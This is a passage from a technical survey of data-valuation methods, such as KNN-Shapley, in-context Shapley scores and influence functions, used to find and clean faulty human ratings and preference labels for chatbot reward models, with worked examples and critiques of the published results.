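Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, cleaned ratings that real users had given a chatbot, whereas researchers usually test data valuation on labels they have flipped themselves. Their system, CMADE (Comparison Model for Automatic Dialog Evaluation), combines neighbour averaging with KNN-Shapley. Given two conversations, it predicts which one gave the user a better experience. A network scores each conversation, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability, so CMADE is in effect a reward model for whole conversations.

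### How far experts agreed with the users

The conversations come from Gunrock, the chatbot that won Amazon's Alexa Prize competition in 2018. After each one, users rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to Gunrock again. Liang and colleagues kept 3,608 conversations about films, all ten turns long. They excluded shorter conversations because these had less content, and longer ones because they exceeded BERT's input limit.

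Users gave 44% of these conversations a five and 11% a one. People who give up on a chatbot may also never rate it. Users rated fewer than half of the conversations in the previous year's competition, according to *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018).

An expert read 50 of the conversations rated five and gave 27 of them a four or less. The expert may just use the scale more strictly than the users did, so this doesn't mean that 54% of the fives are wrong. Comparing conversations avoids that problem, so the researchers drew about 400 random pairs. For each pair, two people with experience of dialogue systems chose the conversation that would have made them more likely to come back as a user, or answered "cannot tell". Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.83.

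The last row of this table shows how often the experts contradicted the users' ratings. The row above it follows from the overall distribution of ratings.

| Gap between the two ratings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of random pairs | 28% | 28% | 21% | 14% | 9% |
| Experts preferred the lower-rated conversation | – | 45% | 38% | 22% | 16% |

If a developer turned these ratings into preference pairs, more than a quarter of the pairs would be ties, and the experts would disagree with about 35% of the others. When two users' ratings differ by only one point, they predict the experts' preference barely better than chance. Keeping only pairs with gaps of three or four points would cut the disagreement to about 19%. That would discard three quarters of the pairs, but 3,608 conversations make 6.5 million pairs, so plenty would remain. The paper's comparisons don't include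 this crude filter, which would have been a useful baseline.

A rating is "wrong" here if it doesn't meet the experts' standard. A user who laughed at a confused chatbot and wanted to come back could honestly rate the conversation five, even if an expert reading the transcript would call it a failure.

### Learning an embedding without ratings

CMADE cleans the ratings in three stages:

1. Learn an embedding of conversations without looking at any ratings.
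2. Replace each rating with the average rating of the 50 nearest conversations, and train on the result.
3. Value the original ratings against 200 expert-judged pairs, remove the harmful ones and train again.

For the embedding, the researchers made two damaged copies of every training conversation. They replaced something the user said in one copy, and something the chatbot said in the other, with a random line from another conversation. In the paper's example, a user has just seen a Spider-Man film and the chatbot asks for a score out of ten. In the damaged copy, the chatbot instead remarks on how famous actors can get and offers to talk about Scarlett Johansson.

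BERT then learns to score each real conversation above its damaged copies. To do this, it has to represent whether each line follows sensibly from the one before, so conversations that flow well, or break down in similar ways, should end up close together. This grouping reflects quality more closely than the grouping by subject that general-purpose embeddings tend to produce. Because this training uses no ratings, the network can't have memorised their errors.

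But coherence is only part of what makes a conversation enjoyable. When the researchers used this network's scores directly to predict the experts' choices, 62.0% of the predictions were correct.

### Averaging the ratings of 50 neighbours

The neighbour filters described so far flag some labels and leave the rest alone. CMADE's second stage adjusts every rating.

A user might give a conversation a five even though the chatbot misheard them three times. If its 50 nearest neighbours have 15 ones, 12 twos, 10 threes, 7 fours and 6 fives, its new rating is their average, 2.54. A smoother conversation is rated three, but its neighbours have 2 ones, 3 twos, 5 threes, 10 fours and 30 fives, so its new rating is 4.26. The first conversation was originally rated two points higher than the second, but after averaging it is rated 1.7 points lower. CMADE trains on random pairs of conversations labelled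 this way and skips ties.

Individual ratings in this dataset have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so an average of 50 unrelated ratings would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 (1.4 divided by √50). A gap of 1.7 between two averages is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. However, an unusual conversation loses its own rating and gets one that belongs to a different sort of conversation.

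Like the other neighbour filters, averaging cannot correct errors that neighbours share. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chatbot in production, gives several examples. Users often gave a thumbs up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it, so a model trained on their ratings preferred wordy answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and goodnights, which rewarded flattery. The nearest neighbours of a warm goodbye are other warm goodbyes with the same inflated ratings, so averaging leaves its rating inflated. The developers used the models trained on these ratings only as an extra score when ranking candidate responses, and did not train the chatbot directly against them.

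### Valuing ratings with expert comparisons

A misleading rating still affects its neighbours' averages, so the third stage looks for such ratings and removes them. The trusted set is 200 of the expert-judged pairs. Because these are comparisons and the training labels are ratings of single conversations, the researchers had to adapt KNN-Shapley to connect the two.

Take one expert pair and a subset S of the training conversations. For each conversation in the pair, a k-NN predictor adds up the ratings of the K nearest conversations in S and divides by K. The utility is the gap between the two predictions, counted in the experts' direction:

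> v(S) = predicted rating of the better conversation − predicted rating of the worse one

When the second conversation in the pair is better, the printed formula mistakenly subtracts a prediction from itself, which always gives zero. The theorem that follows uses the correct difference.

By the condition about sums, the Shapley value of a difference is the difference of two Shapley values, so each conversation in the pair can have its own calculation. Sort the N training conversations by their distance from it, and let y_m be the rating of the m-th nearest. The recursion is the one for KNN-Shapley, with ratings in place of matching labels:

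> s_N = y_N / N
>
> s_m = s_{m+1} + (y_m − y_{m+1})/K × min(K, m)/m

A training conversation's value for the pair is its s for the better conversation minus its s for the worse one.

Suppose there are four training conversations, A to D, and K is 2. A and B went smoothly, and users rated them 5 and 4. In C and D the chatbot kept mishearing the user, but users rated C 1 and D 5. The better conversation in the expert pair also went smoothly, and its neighbours from nearest to farthest are A, B, C, D. In the worse one the chatbot often misheard the user, and its neighbours in the same order are D, C, B, A.

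| Conversation | Rating | s for the better one | s for the worse one | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.92 | 1.25 | +0.67 |
| B | 4 | 1.42 | 0.92 | +0.50 |
| C | 1 | −0.08 | −0.58 | +0.50 |
| D | 5 | 1.25 | 1.42 | −0.17 |

For example, C is the third-nearest to the better conversation, so its s for that conversation is 1.25 + (1 − 5)/2 × 2/3 = −0.08. The four values add up to 1.5, which is the gap between the predictions of 4.5 and 3.0. Only D has a negative value, because its high rating is near the conversation that the experts judged worse. Removing D widens the gap to 2.0. C's rating of 1 has the same value as B's rating of 4, because a low rating near a bad conversation is as informative as a high rating near a good one.

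CMADE averages these values over the 200 expert pairs, with K set to 50. The calculation took less than five seconds. The researchers then removed the conversations whose ratings made the predictions worse, made new training pairs from the original ratings of the rest, and continued training the second-stage network. One conversation with a negative value was rated five, even though the chatbot failed twice to recognise the Harry Potter films, changed the subject to superheroes and misheard the answer "super man", and the user said "stop i gotta go".

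Liang and colleagues chose the gap as their utility because it leads to a simple formula, unlike the share of pairs predicted correctly. But widening the gap from 1 to 2 on a pair that the predictor already gets right counts as much as moving another pair's gap from −0.5 to +0.5, which corrects a mistake. A rating can therefore have a positive value without helping the predictor get any pair right.

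The gap has an advantage that the paper doesn't mention. If S has K members or fewer, both conversations in the pair have all of S as their neighbours, so the two predictions are equal and the utility is zero. Wang and Jia's objection to dividing by K when there are fewer than K votes therefore makes no difference here. The credit from tiny training sets, which Yang and colleagues blame for inflated values, also cancels. Zero is probably a better cutoff for CMADE than for ordinary KNN-Shapley, though this inference rests on the formula, because Yang and colleagues measured inflation only in classification.

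### What each stage added

The researchers tested CMADE on the 203 expert pairs they hadn't used for cleaning, and compared it with versions that lacked one or more stages. "Uncleaned" models train on the original ratings. The last column converts the published accuracy into a number of pairs.

| Version | Accuracy | Pairs correct, of 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned, predicts one of five ratings | 58.1% | 118 |
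| Uncleaned, predicts the rating as a number | 64.0% | 130 |
| Uncleaned, trained on pairs | 73.0% | 148 |
| Same, with the 200 expert pairs added to the training data | 74.9% | 152 |
| Shapley removal only | 71.4% | 145 |
| Averaging only | 75.5% | 153 |
| Averaging and removal | 76.4% | 155 |
| Embedding stage only | 62.0% | 126 |
| Embedding stage and removal | 78.8% | 160 |
| Embedding stage and averaging | 83.7% | 170 |
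| All three stages | 89.2% | 181 |

Even without cleaning, the pairwise model agrees with experts more often than its training labels do. About 65% of the comparisons implied by users' ratings match the experts' view, but the model trained on such comparisons matched it 73% of the time. One would expect this if many of the label errors are random and partly cancel during training.

On its own, Shapley removal got three fewer pairs right than no cleaning. It added about two when it followed averaging without the embedding stage, and 11 when it followed both embedding and averaging. Liang and colleagues conclude that more aggressive cleaning depends more heavily on a good embedding, and should therefore come last. This is plausible because if an embedding puts a few unsuitable conversations among the 50 neighbours, the average shifts only slightly, whereas a misplaced expert pair can cause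 a good rating to be deleted.

But the experiment only leaves stages out and never changes their order, so it can't show whether removing bad ratings first and then averaging the rest would do worse. It shows more clearly that the embedding stage matters, since averaging and removal together got 26 more pairs right with it than without it.

Two other comparisons are missing. No version was trained on the original ratings after the embedding stage, so we can't tell from the table how much of the 83.7% comes from averaging and how much from the better starting point. Nor was any version trained further on all the original ratings after the first two stages, which would separate the effect of removal from that of longer training. The paper reports that k-NN predictors improved, up to a point, as the researchers removed low-valued conversations, and got worse when they removed conversations at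 random. It describes a similar trend for a retrained model, so removal probably accounts for a good part of the improvement.

The row for the embedding stage with removal is doubtful, because the paper gives a kappa of 0.628, which would correspond to an accuracy of about 81% instead of the 78.8% listed. Kappa and accuracy are consistent in all the other rows.

### Expert pairs as a filter or as training data

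A developer with 200 expert judgements could train on them directly. The paper says this is much less efficient than using them for cleaning, and compares 74.9% for direct training with 89.2% for cleaning. That comparison isn't fair, because the 89.2% also includes gains from the embedding stage and averaging, neither of which uses the expert pairs.

From the same uncleaned model, training on the expert pairs gave 74.9% and using them for Shapley removal gave 71.4%. The difference is only seven pairs, but it favours training on the expert pairs. To settle which use is better, the researchers would have had to add the expert pairs to the training data after the first two stages and compare the result with 89.2%.

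A follow-up study has a better comparison. Liang, Liang and Yu (2021), in *HERALD*, trained a model to notice when users lose interest in a conversation. They had no user ratings, so they wrote rules that labelled each user turn automatically, then cleaned those labels with ordinary KNN-Shapley and a small expert-labelled set. They tested this on Gunrock and on ConvAI2, a collection of typed conversations with several chatbots. These are the balanced accuracies, which average the model's accuracy on interested and uninterested turns:

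| Training | Gunrock | ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels | 80.6% | 78.8% |
| Automatic labels, then the expert labels | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| Automatic labels, cleaned with the expert labels | 86.2% | 86.2% |

Here the expert labels were clearly more useful for cleaning than as extra training data. One likely reason is that each expert label can affect the values of many training examples during cleaning, but adds only one example to the training data. The experts labelled the set for each collection in less than an hour.

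The errors in HERALD's labels were also systematic, because a rule makes the same mistake every time. One rule treated "disagree" as a sign of boredom when a user was defending a film. The filter caught this example and another in which the speech recogniser had dropped the word "don't" from a user's refusal to talk about films. On Gunrock, two other ways of valuing data, influence functions and TracIn, reached about 83%, below KNN-Shapley but better than training on the expert labels.

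HERALD also complicates the lesson about embeddings, because removal worked even though its embedding came from a network trained on the noisy labels, with no separate stage for learning from damaged conversations. Perhaps HERALD's automatic labels were good enough to train a usable embedding, while the users' ratings in CMADE were not.

### How much 203 pairs can show

On the 203 test pairs, CMADE's accuracy is 89.2% (95% interval 85% to 93.5%), compared with 73.0% (67% to 79%) for the uncleaned model, so the whole system is clearly better than no cleaning. The paper's standard errors for kappa are too small by a factor of about 1.4. They match a test set of 406 items, possibly because the researchers counted each pair in both orders.

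The evidence for the final stage is weaker. The intervals around 83.7% and 89.2% overlap, but both versions were tested on the same pairs, so how often their answers differed matters more than the overlap. If the complete system corrected 11 mistakes and made no new ones, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. If it corrected 23 and made 12 new ones, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eleven. The paper reports only the totals and doesn't show how much the results vary across repeated training runs.

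The test pairs are also easier than real ones. The researchers removed every pair that the experts marked "cannot tell", which makes sense for a test with right answers, but a deployed model has to score those conversations too. If they made up 10% of all pairs and the model could only guess on them, its accuracy would fall from 89.2% to about 85%. On the remaining pairs, CMADE has little room to improve, because a kappa of 0.83 means the two experts agreed on roughly nine pairs in ten.

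The researchers split the expert judgements by pair and don't report whether they prevented the same conversation from appearing in both halves. If they drew the pairs independently, about a fifth of the test pairs would include a conversation that had also guided the cleaning, which could make the result look slightly better than it is.

All the conversations involve one chatbot, one subject and exactly ten turns. This makes rating them harder in one way, since the model can't rely on differences between good and bad chatbots. But it makes finding comparable conversations easier, because the 50 nearest neighbours of a film conversation are always film conversations. A general assistant's users ask about tax, poetry and medication, so 50 neighbours with comparable quality may not exist. A damaged conversation from 2018 is also easy to spot. Modern chatbots are rarely so incoherent, so coherence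 would separate good responses from bad ones less well. A developer could easily replace BERT, but would also need a different task to train the embedding.

### Later work on the same problem

Wang and colleagues cite both CMADE and HERALD as applications of KNN-Shapley to language but did not repeat either experiment. HERALD reused the removal step on different labels, which gives the step some support, although Weixin Liang, who led the CMADE study, and Zhou Yu worked on both papers. KNN-Shapley failed in a 2026 test on language-model data, which the next section covers.

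The idea of using a few careful labels to correct many careless ones has lasted better than the particular method. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, apply it to reward models trained on a like or a dislike for each response, which users give more readily than comparisons. They train a network to estimate two chances for every response: μ, that a good response gets a dislike, and ν, that a bad one gets a like. If r is 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike, the corrected label is

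> (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ at 5% and ν at 30%, a like becomes 1.08 and a dislike becomes −0.46. These values average exactly 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones, even though each falls outside the range 0 to 1. The network learns its estimates by making the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels of similar responses, so, like CMADE, it needs an embedding that reflects quality.

CleanRM keeps every label and uses the estimated chances to adjust the training loss, so an unreliable like still contributes to training, whereas CMADE either keeps or discards it. Pan and colleagues prove that if the estimates are right, the adjusted loss equals, on average, the loss on clean labels. In their experiments, CleanRM beat other methods for handling noisy labels.

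## Valuing preference data for large language models

KNN-Shapley is fast because it replaces the model a developer wants to train with a vote among neighbours. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, object that this measures an example's contribution to the vote, which may differ from its contribution to the real model.

The mismatch is likely to be large for a model that writes text. A k-NN predictor gives an example credit when its label matches, but two good answers to a question rarely match word for word, so someone first has to reduce each answer to a label such as "helpful" or "unhelpful". If a rater liked an answer with invented references, that answer counts as helpful and gets credit from every helpful answer nearby.

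Retraining the real model on many subsets takes too much compute. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, estimate that 100 DPO runs on Anthropic-HH would take 2,600 hours on an A100 data-centre chip, and Data Shapley can need thousands of runs. Their alternative, developed at Google, needs no training.

### Showing the model a neighbour

A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Song and colleagues use this ability, called in-context learning, to test whether two training examples support each other:

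1. Embed all the prompts in the dataset and find the 15 nearest neighbours of each.
2. Measure the log-likelihood of an example's recorded label, which is the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives it.
3. Put one neighbour and its label into the prompt as a demonstration, and measure the log-likelihood again.
4. Repeat this for each of the other neighbours.

For a preference pair, the model receives the conversation and both responses in random order, and the recorded label is the number of the response the rater chose. For a rated response, the method measures the log-likelihood of its full text.

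The embedding only has to find prompts on similar topics, which general-purpose embeddings do well. The language model compares the responses itself, so preference pairs don't need features that change sign.

Suppose a pair has three neighbours instead of 15:

| Demonstration in the prompt | Probability of the recorded label | Change in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | – |
| Neighbour 1 | 0.30 | −0.69 |
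| Neighbour 2 | 0.45 | −0.29 |
| Neighbour 3 | 0.20 | −1.10 |

The average change is −0.69, so similar examples make this label look less likely. The method then compares this average with the neighbours' own averages, because some topics produce larger changes than others. If the neighbours' averages are 0.10, −0.05 and 0.20, the four averages together have a mean of −0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.35. The pair's received-influence score is therefore (−0.69 + 0.11)/0.35, or about −1.7.

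The exerted-influence score measures the effect in the other direction, from the pair to those that have it as a neighbour. If the pair is a neighbour of two other pairs and lowers the log-likelihood of their labels by 0.40 and 0.80, its average influence is −0.60. The method standardises this average in the same way.

The uniqueness score depends only on the neighbour lists:

> uniqueness = 1 − (number of examples that have this one as a neighbour) / (number of neighbours it has)

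Here the score is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. An example on no other example's neighbour list scores 1, while one in the middle of a crowded topic can score far below zero. With 15 neighbours, a score above 0.9 means the example is on at most one list. Song and colleagues never delete such examples, which make up 1.5% of Anthropic-HH, because examples on rare topics have no reliable neighbours against which to check their labels.

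### How close this comes to a Shapley value

With 15 neighbours, a full Shapley calculation would need a prediction for each of the 32,768 subsets of neighbours that could go in the prompt. The shortcut uses only the effect of adding each neighbour to an empty prompt, which is why the method is called "first-order".

In the earlier example with two copies of a good reply, A and B, and a mislabelled reply, C, the Shapley values were +14, +14 and −16. With the shortcut, the first-order scores would be +30, +30 and −12. These put the three replies in the same order but give each copy full credit, without accounting for the other.

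Song and colleagues checked the shortcut on 200 HelpSteer2 responses by comparing it with full values estimated from 20 random orders of the neighbours. Estimating the full values took 301 predictions per response, compared with 16 for the shortcut. The two rankings correlated positively for every response, with an average correlation of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

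The paper describes 0.66 as close to 0.73, the agreement between two estimates from ten orders each. But the maximum possible score is higher, about 0.9 by the standard correction, because an estimate from all 20 orders is less noisy than one from ten. The shortcut ranks neighbours fairly well but loses some information.

### The comparison with KNN-Shapley

For KNN-Shapley, Song and colleagues converted HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, which run from 0 to 4, into a binary label for whether the score was at least 3. The resulting values had a correlation of 0.0003 with the full in-context values across 1,960 responses used as demonstrations.

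The researchers also compared the average in-context values of the best and worst 5% of demonstrations according to each method. The two groups differed by 3.7 units of log-likelihood for KNN-Shapley, which could easily be chance, and by 23.3 for the exerted-influence score.

These results are weaker evidence against KNN-Shapley than they seem. They measure agreement with in-context value, which only the new score was built to approximate. The two correlations were also calculated differently. The 0.66 is an average of 200 correlations, each among the neighbours of one response, while the 0.0003 pools demonstrations from many neighbourhoods.

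The comparison shows that KNN-Shapley values, computed from a crude helpfulness label, don't predict how a response affects a language model when it appears in the prompt. The values might still help find wrong labels, but neither of the paper's audits measured how many they would have caught. An example's effect in a prompt may also differ from its effect in training.

### Auditing top ratings in HelpSteer2

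The HelpSteer2 audit covered 8,433 responses with the top helpfulness score of 4. Song and colleagues flagged 344 with an exerted-influence score below −2, since a genuinely excellent response shouldn't make other excellent responses less likely. For each, they searched for a similar response that a rater had scored 0 or 1 on a similar prompt, which produced 70 pairs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged that the two ratings contradicted each other in 18 of the 70 pairs, compared with 4 of 70 pairs built from unflagged responses. In one contradictory pair, two students had asked for studies about road-reporting systems, and both responses appeared to invent their sources, but one was rated 4 and the other 1.

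The filter probably missed most contradictions. Without it, the same search would have produced 2,610 pairs. If 4 in 70 of the remaining 2,540 are contradictions, the filter missed about 145 and found roughly one in nine. The estimate is rough because it depends on only four confirmed cases.

### Auditing 160,800 preference pairs

For Anthropic-HH, Song and colleagues flagged the 8,500 pairs (5.3% of the training data) whose received-influence scores were farthest from the median in either direction. They used Gemini to check each flagged pair alongside the neighbour that had most lowered its label's likelihood. Gemini classified 32.4% of the flagged pairs' labels as faulty, compared with 14.9% for randomly chosen pairs.

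A similar audit of the test data found a conversation in which a user who had been drinking asked about driving home. The rater preferred a response that suggested a test drive to one that recommended a bus or an Uber.

Very low and very high scores indicate different problems. A label with a very low score looks ordinary until the model is given raters' labels for similar pairs. When the score is very high, the label's probability under the model is low from the start, typically about 2.5%, and demonstrations almost inevitably raise it. High scores therefore mostly identify labels that the model already treats as unlikely, and a developer could find many of these without using neighbours.

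A separate comparison, with about 350 pairs in each group, shows how much depends on the choice of score:

| Pairs judged | Label faulty |
|---|---|
| Random | 19.7% |
| Lowest received influence | 32.1% |
| Highest received influence | 36.6% |
| Lowest exerted influence | 19.2% |
| Highest exerted influence | 18.0% |

The exerted-influence score worked on HelpSteer2 but did no better than random selection here. Either score may fail on a new dataset, so developers should test both on their trusted set.

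As on HelpSteer2, the audit misses most of the errors. If 14.9% of all labels are faulty, the dataset has about 24,000 faulty pairs, and the 8,500 flagged pairs include 2,750 of them, again about one in nine.

### A language model as the judge

All these error rates depend on Gemini's judgement, because the researchers collected no new human labels. Gemini assessed both flagged and random pairs, so if it is generally strict, that affects both rates. A bias that Gemini shares with the scoring model, Qwen3.5-9B, is more worrying. The filter selects labels that are unlikely under Qwen, and if Gemini was trained on similar text, the same labels may be unlikely under Gemini too.

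For the smaller audit of the test data, Song and colleagues added Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges alongside Gemini. All three gave the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs. Gemini judged 191 labels wrong, at least two judges agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. Having people re-rate a few hundred pairs would have been a better check.

The researchers also trained Qwen on the original data with DPO and tracked its behaviour on the labels that Gemini had flagged as faulty. After 1,200 steps, the model's preferences matched 41% of the flagged labels and 71% of a clean sample. At step 100, the two groups had almost equal losses, but later training would move the model away from 57% of the flagged labels, compared with 37% of the clean ones. The flagged labels do conflict with the rest of the data, but the honest choices of a minority of raters would also conflict with it.

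### Cost, and a simpler rival

Scoring all 160,800 pairs took 9.7 hours of A100 time and 8,500 calls to Gemini. Having Gemini judge every pair would have needed 19 times as many calls. TracIn, which compares training updates, would have taken an estimated 100 hours.

A much simpler method was slightly better at finding faulty labels. Song and colleagues trained the model with DPO for 600 steps and ranked the pairs by their loss, which gave an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.657 for received influence. At 128 pairs per step, the model had by then seen fewer than half of the pairs, and none more than once, so it had little chance to memorise wrong labels. The time required was similar, between 8.4 and 12.4 hours.

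The paper objects that this ranking is available only after training has begun, although the audit was meant to guide training. But a developer could stop after 600 steps, clean the data and start again.

### Did repairing the labels help?

Song and colleagues trained Qwen from scratch on the original data and on three cleaned versions. For the first, they deleted the pairs that Gemini had confirmed as faulty. For the second, they flipped the faulty labels and deleted only the pairs where neither label in Gemini's comparison was right. For the third, they deleted nearly every pair the score had flagged, without using Gemini to check them.

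The table gives reward accuracy on the full test set and on 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed.

| Training data | Pairs used | Accuracy, full test set | Correct, of 142 reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160,490 | 68.45% | 98 |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 156,660 | 68.76% | 102 |
| All flagged pairs deleted | 152,146 | 68.79% | 103 |
| Repaired | 159,516 | 68.96% | 100 |
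| Repaired, other run | 159,516 | 68.55% | 103 |

The paper's main reported gain is half a percentage point, from 68.45% to 68.96%, or about 44 of 8,535 test pairs. The other run on the repaired data, which used an earlier version of the training software, gained a tenth of a point. The improvement could be mostly luck, because the two repaired runs differed so much and there was only one run on the original data.

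On the 142 reversed pairs, the largest gain among the main runs was five pairs, and the repaired version gained two. Gemini also chose the correct labels for these pairs, so a model trained on Gemini's corrections has an advantage on them.

A replication with five runs each on the original and repaired data gives firmer evidence. All ten runs resumed from the same checkpoint at step 1,000 and continued to step 1,254. Every repaired run beat every original run on the 142 pairs, by an average of 3.6 points, again about five pairs. On the whole test set, with Gemini's corrections, the gain was 0.15 points, about the size of the ordinary variation between runs.

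Small gains are unsurprising, since the repair changed or removed only 2.4% of the training pairs. If Gemini's error rate for random pairs is right, about 20,000 faulty labels remained.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate an example's effect in training, whereas in-context scores measure its effect in a prompt. An influence function estimates how the loss on a validation example would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. The validation examples serve as the trusted set. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and researchers brought it to neural networks in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, from a previous maximum of 300 million.

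The calculation starts from gradients. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each of the model's weights increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If a training example and a validation example have similar gradients, a training step on one also lowers the loss on the other. The full formula corrects for curvature:

> influence = −(gradient of the validation example) · H⁻¹ (gradient of the training example)

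The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. H, the Hessian, is a table describing how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. A positive influence means the training example raises the validation loss, so it is harmful.

Suppose a model has two weights, with a gradient of (3, −2) on the training example and (1, 1) on the validation example. Without H, the dot product is 3 − 2 = 1, so the training example looks helpful. Now suppose the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Multiplying the training gradient by H⁻¹ here means dividing each entry by its curvature, which gives (0.3, −2). The dot product becomes −1.7 and the influence +1.7, so the example is harmful. The rest of the training data tightly constrains the first weight, so the example mostly moves the second weight, in the wrong direction.

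Leaving out H gives a cheaper score called gradient similarity.

### Pruning preference data with influence functions

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tested both scores on TL;DR, a dataset of summary pairs labelled with the one a person preferred. To save computation, they kept only about 8,500 pairs with short summaries and removed the original posts. The reward model therefore couldn't be used to judge whether a summary was accurate, only whether it resembled those people preferred.

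The researchers trained about 1.2 million added weights on top of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Even for this small set of weights, H would have more than a trillion entries. The conjugate-gradient method avoids writing out H by repeatedly improving an estimate of the corrected gradient. They averaged each training pair's influence over 100 validation pairs, removed the most harmful pairs and retrained from the start.

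Removing the worst 10% of pairs raised test accuracy by 1.5 points compared with training on all of them. That is 15 more correct answers on 1,000 test pairs, and the difference was not statistically significant. Removing 15% gave about the same accuracy as removing none. Removing the pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most harmful worked about as well as removing pairs at random.

Gradient similarity was better than influence functions at finding helpful pairs. When the researchers removed the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity ranked highest, accuracy fell to chance, but when they removed the 30% that influence functions ranked highest, accuracy was about 56%.

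Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature explains the difference. In their view, a helpful pair teaches the model something new, in directions where the rest of the data has had little effect and the loss is fairly flat. H then makes little difference, so the simple score works. A harmful pair pushes the model against what it learned from the other data, in directions where the loss is steep, and only the full formula measures how unusual that push is.

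The explanation doesn't fit all of the results. If H made little difference for helpful pairs, the two scores should have picked the same ones, but their overlap was close to chance. The scores agreed strongly on the most harmful pairs, where the explanation predicts the biggest differences, so the apparent advantage of influence functions in removing those pairs may be noise.

### Finding a shared bias

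Influence functions look more useful in a test of biased labels, which neighbour filters tend to miss. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used 15,000 helpfulness pairs from Anthropic-HH. They changed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses in one version and 4.2% to favour flattering responses in another. For each bias, they built a validation set whose chosen responses didn't have it.

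The AUROC was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for a k-NN method and other simple detectors. The k-NN method measured each training pair's distance from the validation pairs and didn't take a vote of the neighbours' labels, so this comparison didn't test the neighbour filters described earlier.

The researchers then applied the length detector to the original human labels and had people check the 100 most suspicious pairs. They judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 tied, compared with 13 wrong in a random sample of 100. More than half of the flags were not errors, but the result is more convincing than the Google audit's error rates because people made the judgements.

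As few as 50 validation pairs were enough to detect bias. The content of the pairs mattered more than their number, since taking them from HelpSteer2 instead of Anthropic-HH reduced the AUROC to 0.62. A developer also has to suspect a particular bias before building a validation set that can reveal it. Min and colleagues reduced the resources needed by compressing each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs took 11 hours, and calculating influence then took a minute and a half.

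### The highest scores are not always best

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers should keep only the pairs with the most helpful influence. They split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by gradient similarity and continued DPO training on each third.

The lowest-scoring third of pairs made the model worse on held-out pairs, as expected, while the middle third gave steady improvement. The highest-scoring third helped at first, but the model then overfitted, widening the reward gap on some pairs while shrinking it on many others. The researchers attribute this to imperfect validation labels, since a very high score may mean that a pair matches the quirks of the validation set.

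Calculating the scores for these 5,000 pairs took up to ten hours, even without H. The researchers replaced the scores with two measures that together took five minutes to compute. The first is how much the loss on a pair falls in a copy of the model trained on the validation set, and the second is how strongly the current model already prefers the chosen response. The researchers kept pairs in the middle range on both.

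Training Llama-3.1-8B on the 64% of pairs that passed this test raised its average win rate against its starting version from 78% to 87%, as judged by a language model. Training on a random 64% of pairs gave a win rate of 75%.

The useful pairs also differed between models, with more overlap within a model family than between families. This is a reason not to treat a low influence score as proof of a wrong label. Whether a rater made a mistake doesn't depend on the model being trained, but influence depends partly on what that model has already learned.

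### In-Run Data Shapley

Influence functions are usually computed using only the finished model. Wang and colleagues' In-Run Data Shapley instead adds up each example's contribution during training.

Training consists of many small updates, each based on a batch of examples. For each update, the method estimates how much the validation loss would have fallen with only some of the batch. Because the update is small, the loss changes almost in a straight line, and an example's share is

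> value in one update = learning rate × (gradient of the validation example · gradient of the training example)

Suppose the learning rate, which sets the size of the update, is 0.01, and two training examples have dot products of 5 and −2 with the validation example. The first lowers the validation loss by 0.05, and the second raises it by 0.02. Under the straight-line approximation, an example's contribution doesn't depend on the other examples in the batch, so the method doesn't need to average over different orders. Because of the condition about sums, it can then add up an example's values over the whole run.

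This simple version gives the same scores as an idealised form of TracIn. Like the first-order in-context score, it gives each duplicate full credit. A more accurate version adds a curvature term that splits credit among similar examples in a batch, but it roughly doubles the training time.

Computing a separate gradient for every example would make training far slower. Wang and colleagues instead calculate the dot products from numbers that an ordinary update already produces, so the simple version of their method adds almost no time.

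The method was tested on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on about ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a large text collection. About 16% of the texts had negative values. A new model trained without them reached the same test loss with about 25% fewer updates. Some of the removed texts were junk, but others may simply have differed from the validation texts.

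The experiment used ordinary text, so it doesn't show whether the method finds wrong preference labels. The value of the training data also changed during training. With mathematical validation texts, general web pages helped at first, then briefly did harm, and finally made almost no difference. Preference training often goes through the data only once, so a pair's value could depend partly on when it comes up.

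The validation set also has to exist before training starts, and the fast calculation assumes plain gradient descent. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) points out that developers almost always train modern models with Adam and similar methods. These methods rescale the update for each weight, so the fast calculation doesn't carry over to them directly.

### Valuing whole sources

A developer who buys preference data from several suppliers may want to know which supplier's data help most. In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) calculate one Shapley value for each source. With nine sources, the usual method would train a model on each of the 511 possible combinations, while their method trains nine models, one per source.

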